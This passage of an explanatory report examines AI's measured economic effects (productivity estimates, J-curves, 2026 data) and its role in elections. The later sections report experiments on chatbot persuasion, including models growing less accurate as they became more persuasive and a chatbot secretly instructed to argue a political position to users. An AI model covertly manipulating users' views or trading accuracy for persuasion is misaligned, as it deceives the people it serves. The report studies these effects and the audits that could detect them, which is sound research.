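The calculation depends on researchers spending their time sensibly, and on a line of AI's code being worth as much as a line of their own. Kwa notes that AI may need more lines for the same result, and that people may write code of little use because it is easy or fun. If AI used 1.83 times as many lines, the estimate would fall to about 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Demirer and colleagues' finding that AI inflated lines of code more than any other measure is a further reason for caution. Kwa's argument does show that a strict bottleneck can't be a complete explanation, because people reorganise their work around whatever has become easier.

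### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Software is an unusually favourable case because a computer can run a program as soon as someone has written it, whereas a biologist may need months in a laboratory to test a new idea. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of this time back into research.

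If a scientist works 40 hours a week and uses the seven hours AI saves as productively as the rest, output should rise by about a fifth. But Gamble notes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that nearly half of the scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu told Gamble that the tasks AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

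Scientists spend some of their time checking AI outputs, as Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) notes. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. All three researchers work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. After about a third of their requests, the scientists came back to ask for an explanation, a check or a revision, and they did so more often when the request needed more expertise.

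In OpenAI's survey, 98% of the scientists expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. METR's developers were also confident before their trial, so this result is better evidence of enthusiasm than of discoveries. The seven hours are also self-reported, and nobody in the Google survey timed the scientists' work.

A growing backlog may lead to better science, because a laboratory that can run five experiments a year could pick the best five from fifty ideas instead of running the only five it has. That depends on how well scientists, or AI, can tell good ideas from bad ones before the experiment, which neither survey measured.

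Bottlenecks also limit how much AI helps people who want to do harm. In the 2025 laboratory trial of novices making a virus, the group with AI got further through most of the steps than the group without it, but no more of its members finished. This limit can disappear quickly once AI can do the slow part. In the eight-hour job example, making the first half five times faster made the whole job only 1.7 times faster, but making the other half five times faster as well would make the whole job five times faster.

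## How individual gains turn into economic growth, and why it takes time

A programmer who writes twice as much code adds little to a country's output if nobody uses the extra code, or if programming is a small part of the economy. To estimate the total value of everyday assistance, economists need a way to add up savings of different sizes on work of different importance.

### Adding up small savings

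The standard tool is Hulten's theorem, which the American economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a task becomes cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by roughly the saving on that task times the task's share of the economy. For all the tasks that AI affects, that gives:

> productivity gain ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving

If handling invoices takes up 2% of an economy and AI makes it 25% cheaper, total factor productivity rises by about 0.5%. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. News reports more often give labour productivity, or output per hour worked, which also rises when workers get more equipment.

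Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the theorem to estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than about 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, needed four inputs:

- AI could help with about 20% of the economy's tasks, weighted by what people earn for doing them.
- Firms will find it worthwhile to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years.
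- On those tasks, AI will cut labour costs by 27%.
- Labour accounts for about 53.5% of what the tasks cost, and the rest goes on things like equipment.

Twenty per cent times 23% is 4.6% of the economy's tasks. A 27% cut in a cost that makes up 53.5% of the total lowers the total by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

The 23% comes from research on computer vision, in which a firm often had to pay for a custom system for each use. A chatbot usually costs much less to set up. The 27% is the average of the early writing experiment, which found a 40% time saving, and the customer support study, which found a 14% gain. Both used tools that are now several generations old. With Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged, the ten-year gain grows as follows:

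| Share of suitable tasks done with AI | 27% saving | 50% saving | 80% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 2.9% | 5.3% | 8.5% |

If AI could help with 40% of tasks instead of 20%, every figure in the table would double. Acemoglu thinks the true number is probably below 0.66%, because the experiments tested tasks with clear measures of success, and AI will help less with work that lacks them. Allowing for that lowers his estimate to about 0.53%.

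Even the low estimate of 0.66% would add about $220 billion a year to an economy the size of the American one, roughly $33 trillion, once the whole gain has arrived. But the total may include some work that makes people worse off. Acemoglu's example is designing algorithms for online manipulation, which adds to GDP because somebody pays for it.

### Why Anthropic's estimate is sixteen times higher

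Anthropic used the same theorem and got a much larger estimate. The company had its model Claude read 100,000 of its conversations with users and estimate how long each task took and how long a professional would have needed without AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. The company calculated that if the whole American economy adopted such models within ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year and total factor productivity by about 1.1% a year, or about 11% over the decade.

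*AI Economics*, a 2026 explainer, puts the two studies into one formula and attributes the entire gap to the time saved per task. That is only about half right, because Acemoglu also assumes much less adoption. Using his 23% adoption rate in Anthropic's calculation would cut the ten-year gain from 11% to about 2.5%. Using his 27% saving per task instead would cut it to about 2%. With both changes, the gain would be about 0.5%, slightly below Acemoglu's own figure.

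Part of the difference comes from how the two studies count large savings. Acemoglu enters a saving as a plain fraction, so 80% would count as 0.8. Anthropic treats an 80% saving as a fivefold speedup and enters its logarithm, which is 1.61. The logarithm makes sense if people order much more of the work when it gets cheaper. If they want the same amount as before, the plain fraction is more accurate. The two methods nearly agree on a 27% saving, but for an 80% saving the logarithm gives about twice as large a result.

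The 80% is also doubtful. Claude estimated that users finished 4.5 hours of curriculum planning in 11 minutes, but it could not see whether a teacher then spent an evening fixing the plan. Anthropic notes that controlled trials have usually found smaller savings, ranging from 56% down to a net loss of time. Claude is fairly good at estimating how long a task would take without AI, which is the other half of the calculation. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, its estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the real times, compared with 0.50 for developers who knew the projects.

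In January 2026 Anthropic adjusted its productivity forecasts to account for tasks that Claude fails to complete, which roughly halved them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) gives the adjusted forecasts as 1.2 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year for the kind of work people do in Claude's chat application, and 1.0 for the harder mix of tasks that businesses send to the model through their own software.

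However, both studies assume that AI's abilities stay fixed for ten years, which lowers their estimates. Those abilities have already improved a great deal since either study collected its data. Acemoglu's method also counts only AI taking over tasks or helping people do them. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the four channels that his paper describes. His estimate leaves out the other two, which are better automation of work that machines already do and the creation of entirely new tasks.

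### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

Neither calculation shows when the gains will arrive, and earlier technologies suggest they may come late. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how American factories adopted electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. When owners switched to electricity, they at first replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts and belts, so they saved some fuel but little else.

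The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Managers could then place machines in the order the work required, rather than wherever a shaft ran. They could stop one machine without stopping the others, and use lighter single-storey buildings because the buildings no longer had to hold up heavy shafts. But this required a new factory, and few owners would demolish an old one that still made money.

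The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still drove less than 5% of American factory machinery. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors. He wanted to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. They did so in the late 1990s, after he wrote.

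Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson added an accounting explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms that adopt a major new technology spend heavily on training, new procedures and better data. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work but mostly not what it produces, because a new procedure has no price.

Suppose a firm of 100 people moves five of them from serving customers to redesigning how the firm works. Output falls by 5% while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 5%, although the five are building something valuable. Two years later the redesign lets the whole firm produce 10% more, and measured productivity jumps. It is now too high, because the statistics don't count the redesign as an input. On a graph, the dip followed by the rise looks like a J. After counting the hidden investment of this kind tied to computer hardware and software,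 Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

Syverson (2026) says AI is plausibly the newest "general purpose technology", a term for inventions such as electricity that are used across the whole economy. The economist Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, sees the J-curve in individual companies. He told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that some firms have hired people to work out how to use AI but have seen no results yet, most have barely started, and perhaps 10% have found uses that raise their productivity a lot (Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?").

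A J-curve is easy to propose and hard to disprove, because a technology that will never produce gains also costs money at first without producing any. The theory deserves more trust when researchers can observe the hidden investment, as they can in Denmark.

### Hours saved, pay and output in 2026

Three surveys give different estimates of AI use at work, partly because they ask different questions. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that about 55% of American workers had used AI on the job for at least one of eleven listed tasks. According to the commentator Poleg, nearly four in ten employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week in the second quarter of 2026, up from about three in ten in late 2024. Adoption is lower among firms than among workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026)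 reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025.

*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) describes the quarterly survey behind the weekly figure. Respondents who used AI also estimate how many more hours they would have needed without it. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, these estimated savings equaled 1.6% of all American work hours in early 2025 and 2.2% in early 2026, counting the hours of people who don't use AI. For a 40-hour week, 2.2% is about 53 minutes.

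These answers don't fit easily with Acemoglu's estimate. His inputs imply that AI will save about 1.2% of labour costs over ten years, but workers already report saving nearly twice that share of their hours. Workers may overestimate their savings, like the developers METR studied in 2025, who thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. They may also save the time but spend it on longer reports, checking or breaks, so that output doesn't rise. Or Acemoglu's figure may be too low. Reported savings rose by about half a percentage point of hours in a single year. If people turned every saved minute into extra work of the same value, that would add about half a point to annual productivity growth.

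Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark, in 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. They linked the answers to administrative records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, then compared workers who had started using chatbots with similar workers who hadn't, before and after the tools appeared.

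Chatbot use had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day and of people who said they saved a lot of time. Underneath, a good deal was changing:

- At workplaces that encouraged use and provided both training and company chatbots, 93% of workers had tried chatbots, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day.
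- About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with such initiatives had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI's output, compared with 8% elsewhere.
- Most users (85%) put the saved time into other work.
- Users were more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. Too few people had moved to raise the average.

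Humlum and Vestergaard connect this pattern to the bottom of the J-curve, and the training and new tasks are the kind of investment the theory predicts. Their result is weaker evidence about output, which they couldn't measure, because a worker can produce more without being paid more. The records also stop before companies began using AI agents widely, and comparing users with non-users would miss any change that affected both groups.

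Company executives report much the same. Tom's Hardware's *Over 80 percent of companies report no productivity gains from AI* describes a survey of about 6,000 executives. 70% of firms used AI, but over 80% had seen no effect on productivity or employment. On average, the executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

AI has already added to American output in another way, through companies' spending on it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to compare the third quarter of 2026 with a scenario in which companies had expanded their data centres more slowly. Spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but GDP was only about 0.3% higher. Most of the equipment is imported. An imported chip counts as investment but is then subtracted as an import, so it adds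 nothing to GDP. Including the extra amount people spend because share prices have risen brings the total gain in GDP to about 0.6%.

That 0.6% is the effect of building AI, and it would have been the same if nobody found the finished data centres useful. Furman estimates that if the boom ended, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year. He left productivity gains out of the calculation and describes the signs of them as "debatable and not large".

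The official productivity figures look better than that. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate, that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6%. In December, the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the estimate to 4.9%, the fastest quarterly growth since 2020. Quarterly figures move around a lot, as that revision shows, and growth over the whole year was 2.4%. Since the end of 2019, growth has averaged 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% over the previous twelve years.

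Output per hour has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster than its old trend for almost seven years, leaving it about 5% higher than it would otherwise have been. Most of the improvement can't be due to chatbots, which became popular only at the end of 2022. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that the pickup probably reflects earlier causes and that AI's effect on productivity has so far been small. Furman told Yicai that AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total since 2019, roughly a tenth of the extra growth.

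Sceptics doubt that there has been much technological improvement. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working the same people and machines harder. By that measure, total factor productivity grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%. One would expect such slow growth in total factor productivity if AI had done very little, but also at the bottom of a J-curve, when firms have paid for new equipment and procedures that aren't yet productive.

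Carollo and colleagues likewise describe AI's effects on the American labour market so far as small and somewhat mixed. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that technology companies blame AI for layoffs that really result from hiring too many people during the pandemic. But employers can cut jobs without laying anyone off, by hiring fewer beginners. Young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI have lost ground in the United States and Denmark, though Humlum and Vestergaard found that in Denmark the losses were no larger at firms that had adopted chatbots.

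Kulveit and colleagues suggested watching labour's share of the economy for signs that people are gradually losing influence as AI takes over their work. According to the bureau, the share of business output that went to workers fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. But the share had been falling since long before chatbots, so AI is unlikely to be the main reason.

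### Why AI might not take forty years

The factory analogy has an obvious weakness because AI, unlike an electric motor, can help reorganize the business that adopts it. An AI agent can read a company's old documents, write the software that connects its billing system to its warehouse, test the result and train the staff. If AI can do the work of adopting AI, the hidden investment in the J-curve gets cheaper with every new model, so the dip in productivity could be smaller and the wait for gains shorter.

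Some parts of adoption would still move at a human pace. An agent can draft a new procedure for approving loans, but a manager has to accept responsibility for it, a regulator may have to approve it, and the employees whose jobs it removes may resist. New firms avoid much of this. When electricity spread, growing industries that were building new factories could use individual motors from the start. The AI equivalent would be an insurer or accounting firm with very few employees and no old procedures to replace. Such firms could win customers from established companies without waiting for them to change.

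The other argument is that AI can speed up research. Baily, Byrne and colleagues conclude that generative AI is both a general purpose technology and, like the microscope, an invention that makes inventing easier. Hulten's theorem captures the one-time gain from making existing work cheaper, but faster research can raise productivity growth year after year. Suppose new ideas raise total factor productivity by 0.8% a year, and AI makes research 50% more productive, raising that rate to 1.2%. After ten years the economy would be about 4% more productive than without AI, six times Acemoglu's estimate, and the gap would keep widening.

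Carollo and colleagues believe AI is already speeding up some research, citing the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Mathematics is the most favourable case because a proof needs no laboratory and no customers. The scientists in the Google survey who had more untested ideas than before are more typical. A new drug also needs trials, a factory and doctors who will prescribe it, so faster discovery is still followed by slow adoption, as Baily and colleagues caution, based on the history of earlier technologies.

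Researchers could tell within a few years whether AI was breaking the old pattern of slow gains. A Federal Reserve (2026) note proposes tracking public indicators of whether AI's effects remain limited to investment or have started to transform employment and productivity. The strongest sign would be output per hour rising faster in the industries that use AI most, for several years in a row, with the San Francisco measure rising as well. Other signs would be a Danish-style study finding large differences in pay or hours between users and non-users, or established firms rapidly losing customers to new ones with few staff. For research, it would be more useful to count approved drugs and materials on sale than papers, since the number of papers could rise without anyone benefiting.

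Furman expects labour productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Output per hour doubles in 28 years at 2.5% and in about seven at 10%, a rate that no large economy at the technological frontier has ever sustained. Several years of growth above 5% would be hard to reconcile with the view that AI is a technology like electricity.

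### Which harms arrive early

Slow diffusion also delays harm, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to have time to adapt. If an insurer takes ten years to hand its claims department to AI, the layoffs there will be spread over ten years too. A government that can't connect its databases can't use AI to watch everyone recorded in them. The loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear depends on firms and ministries reorganising around AI, so it should happen about as fast as the benefits. A study that finds no change in pay is therefore also evidence that this process has not gone far.

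Other harms need only a phone and a willing user, so they can begin without any reorganisation. A swindler can start using a chatbot the same afternoon, a student can hand in an essay that a chatbot wrote, and a lonely person can spend every evening talking to one. Some benefits are just as quick, such as a patient finally understanding a diagnosis, but they barely appear in GDP because the patient pays little or nothing for the explanation.

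In a hypothetical case, AI will eventually bring $1 trillion a year in benefits and $100 billion a year in everyday harm. Most of the benefits require firms to reorganise, so only 10% have arrived after three years, while the harms come from individuals and have all arrived. Benefits and harms in the third year would both total $100 billion, and someone comparing them might conclude that AI was worth nothing, although its eventual benefits were ten times its harms. If the slow effects turn out to be the harmful ones, early totals could instead make AI look better than it is. They would miss mass job losses or a state that no longer needs its citizens, either of which could take as long to develop as a factory takes to redesign.

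## What elections show about AI fakes and AI persuasion

Anyone with a phone can make a fake video and post it the same day, so this harm can also happen before institutions reorganise. Before the 2024 elections, many people feared that a convincing fake would appear just before polling day and change who won. Elections are a good way to check this fear because they happen on fixed dates, officials count the votes, and the United States has held two national elections since image and voice generators became easy to use.

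### The fake that would decide an election

A deepfake is an AI-made video, image or recording in which a real person appears to do or say something they never did. A deepfake that changed the winner of a national election would come close to dramatic misuse, because a single deliberate act would have put a different government in power.

To change an election result, a fake has to reach people who will vote in the race, some of them have to believe it, and some of the believers have to change their vote. Suppose it reaches 30% of a state's voters, 20% of those believe it, and 5% of the believers switch to the other candidate. Then 0.3% of voters switch, or 15,000 if five million people vote. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between them moves by 30,000 votes, or 0.6 percentage points. The fake would change the result only if the race was already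 closer than that.

The closest the United States came to the feared event was in January 2024, when, shortly before the New Hampshire primary, automated phone calls imitating President Biden's voice urged Democrats not to vote. Biden won the primary anyway. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, institutions rushed to limit such misuse. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections, many requiring disclaimers on synthetic media published close to a vote, and a federal agency gave election officials tips on communicating with the public. No fake came to define the campaign. VICE reported that the Alan Turing Institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's elections in Europe.

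Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* gives a reason to expect this. Voters already receive more messages than they can take in, so one more makes little difference, whether or not AI made it. A fake could matter more where little other information circulates, as in a local race that no newspaper covers. Even there, it isn't clear why AI-made material would work better than a genuine clip or an ordinary lie.

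The election record is better evidence than four years without an AI-assisted epidemic, because dozens of countries voted in 2024. If a fake had a 5% chance of deciding each of 50 elections, there would be only about an 8% chance that fakes decided none of them. But the tools have improved since then, and a fake could have shifted a few thousand votes in a close race without anyone recognising its effect, because nobody can rerun the election without it.

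### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

By 2026, American campaigns were openly using AI-made material in bulk. In May, researchers who track political advertising had found 33 advertisements that AI had generated or enhanced. By early September, they had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent on them, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Reported spending had reached $137 million by late October. After the vote, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported that spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and that 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups.

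By that multiple, campaigns spent less than about $63,000 on AI ads in 2024, so almost any spending in 2026 would have looked like a huge increase. The counts also depend on how hard people look. The Wesleyan Media Project found its ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals, and it describes its total as an undercount. These methods could easily miss an ad with a chatbot-written script but no AI visuals.

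Campaigns paid the $187 million to promote the advertisements, and without AI they would probably have spent much of it promoting others, so the figure also doesn't measure what AI added. For many campaigns, AI was everyday assistance that made an attack advertisement cheaper and quicker to produce.

AI help could still make an advertisement more deceptive. Tuquero (2026) reported in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* that a conservative nonprofit group released AI-generated advertisements misrepresenting the words and positions of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. People viewed fakes of this kind millions of times, often without warning, since more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

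A campaign video can get millions of views without reaching many voters. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates, based on Spencer Pratt's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles, that AI campaign videos mostly spread among online influencers who already like the candidate. That can bring in donations and followers from across the country, but only people in the city can vote for its mayor. In the chain of probabilities for a fake, the audience would be large, but very few people in it could switch their votes.

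Democrats won control of Congress, although Republican groups had paid for most of the AI advertisements. This result doesn't show whether the advertisements helped or hurt Republicans, because many other things affected the vote. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), for example, describes how anger about data centres helped Democrats in key races. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thought that using AI could backfire. She told Axios (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026) that the Texas Republican Ken Paxton would probably have been better off relying on his opponent's real quotes, because neither right nor left trusts AI. To settle the question, a campaign would have to show an AI-made advertisement in some randomly chosen areas and an ordinary one in others, then compare the votes.

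### What voters ask chatbots

Chatbots could also affect elections by answering voters' questions, even if nobody intends to mislead anyone. In October 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 American adults. About half used chatbots, but only 8% were using them for information about the midterms (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of that group wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, and 40% wanted practical information, such as where to vote.

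Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton, tested chatbots and Google's AI summaries on when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. Their accuracy was mostly about 92% to 95%, according to Bode and Groome (2026) in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*. It was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

If 40% of the 8% wanted practical information, that is 3.2% of adults, or roughly 8.5 million people. If each asked one question and the chatbots were wrong 5% to 8% of the time, as in Greene's tests, between about 400,000 and 700,000 people received a wrong answer. Many of those errors would do no harm. For example, a voter who hears the wrong closing time may vote in the morning anyway. The harm added by chatbots also depends on how often a search engine or a neighbour would have misled the same people, which the tests didn't measure. Errors in Spanish are more worrying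 than the average error rate would indicate, because they fall on one group of voters.

Chatbots may even help counter some falsehoods. Mark Krass of the Brennan Center for Justice put election conspiracy theories to six chatbots, which rejected them in a way that Bode and Groome describe as promising. Bode and Groome also report that Jonathan Nagler, a political scientist at New York University, analysed two collections of chatbot conversations and found that between 5% and 18% of the queries were political. People asked for facts far more often than for judgements such as whom to vote for. A chatbot built to win votes for a candidate would therefore rarely be asked for its opinion.

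### AI against expert persuaders

When people agree to discuss politics with a chatbot, it can be very persuasive. In December 2025, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues reported in *Nature* on experiments in which voters talked to a chatbot that argued for a candidate. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by around ten points.

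Three other experiments, with 76,977 participants, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Adapting the argument to the individual and using a larger model had smaller effects. The methods that made models more persuasive did so by getting them to give more information, but they also made that information less accurate.

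*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned more if they did well against the AI.

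| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters, against AI held to human speed and length | 0.0 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers made it write messages of about 50 words and wait about 90 seconds before each one. Without those limits, it replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words.

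The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it delivers. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell when their partner's claims were false. This is more worrying than the AI's victory over the debaters, because it means that a campaign would lose little by letting its chatbot make things up.

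When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, those who had talked to the AI also gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers. But between five and ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

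Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the conditions favoured persuasion. They paid people to take part, and the typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. Few people would give a stranger's chatbot that much attention on their own time, and an advantage that comes from sending more text is lost when people stop reading.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience. It could secretly instruct the chatbot to favour a political cause while giving everyday assistance, and users who trust the chatbot might change their minds gradually without noticing. Short survey experiments can't show how well this would work, because the participants know what they are there to discuss.

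Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service to find out. It had web search, voice input and other features of commercial products. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used the service for four weeks to get accustomed to it. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks, and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week about whatever they liked:

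- The control group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The hidden-persuasion group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening.
- The open-persuasion group used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

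The researchers chose basic income to give persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it can come up in conversations about jobs, household budgets or AI itself.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations), while one open conversation moved them by about 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations). Velez and colleagues also treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. Hidden persuasion changed the vote by about 1 percentage point, with a plausible range from a 1.6-point loss to a 3.7-point gain, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

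One reason for the gap is that many people never saw the argument. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the hidden-persuasion group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never saw the argument in eight weeks, and the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations. It would have had fewer chances to bring up other political topics, such as abortion, which came up in 0.04% of conversations, or immigration, which came up in 0.3%.

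Low exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap between hidden persuasion and open conversation. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised a person's chance of meeting the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on the people it reached was 0.068 standard deviations, about twice the group's average. That is about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Low exposure therefore accounts for roughly a factor of two, and the weaker message for a factor of five. A typical hidden-persuasion conversation contained 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

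Part of the fivefold difference may be due to the effect fading over time. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but a participant might have seen the hidden argument weeks before its effect was measured. Among people who had an opening for the argument within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those it reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the open conversation's. Velez and colleagues warn against treating that comparison as causal, because what people chose to talk about determined who was in the group.

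In a separate test, the same two models moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a single open conversation, so weak models don't explain the result. People whose earlier conversations suggested many openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people with few, but their views didn't change more.

Velez and colleagues argue that manipulation also has a commercial cost. The hidden-persuasion group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But the differences were small, about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and the number of messages people sent did not clearly fall. A company that cared strongly about an election might accept that cost. Outside audits seem a better protection. A chatbot can't argue for a cause without showing its arguments to users, so an auditor can send it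 the same questions every week and look for changes.

The effect outside the experiment could be smaller or larger. It could be smaller because views on abortion or a presidential candidate are probably harder to move than views on basic income, and people who aren't being paid might talk to a chatbot less. It could be larger because the researchers used a restrained instruction and didn't train the models to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study. A provider could also push a general political outlook across many subjects, which would give it more chances to persuade, although auditors would then have more answers to examine.

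### Effect times exposure

The two kinds of evidence fit together in the same sum that gives any diffuse effect:

> overall shift = share of voters reached × change among those reached

The largest effect in the field experiment was 21 points. If all the 8% of adults who asked chatbots about the midterms had one open conversation that moved them by that much, and they voted at the same rate as everyone else, the overall shift would be 8% of 21, or about 1.7 points. Other assumptions give different answers:

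| Who the persuasion reaches | Share of voters | Change among them | Overall shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asks a chatbot about the election, in an open argument | 8% | 21 points | 1.7 points |
| Only those who want help choosing a candidate | 3.2% | 21 points | 0.7 points |
| Everyone who asks about the election, months before the vote | 8% | 3.1 points | 0.25 points |
| All chatbot users, through hidden persuasion | 50% | 1 point | 0.5 points |
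| Open argument, if 30% of voters asked about the election | 30% | 21 points | 6.3 points |

The third row assumes that the effect fades to 15% of its original size, as the AI's did in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues. In the fourth row, the plausible range for hidden persuasion extends to 3.7 points, which the experiment is too small to rule out. That would give an overall shift of almost 1.9 points, more than in the first row. A weak effect on half the country can produce as large an overall shift as a strong effect on the few people who ask.

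For most elections, 1.7 points is too high even as an upper limit. It assumes that chatbots can persuade people to support a candidate as easily as basic income, and that every chatbot argues openly, for the same side, with everyone who asks about the election. The chatbot that argued for Harris moved opposing voters by about four points on a preference scale, not 21. Few people's conversations with chatbots are about voting, either. Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues show that in late September 2026 only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. The share of voters who ask could be higher, since a person may ask once among hundreds of conversations, but the figures suggest that a partisan chatbot would have few chances to persuade voters.

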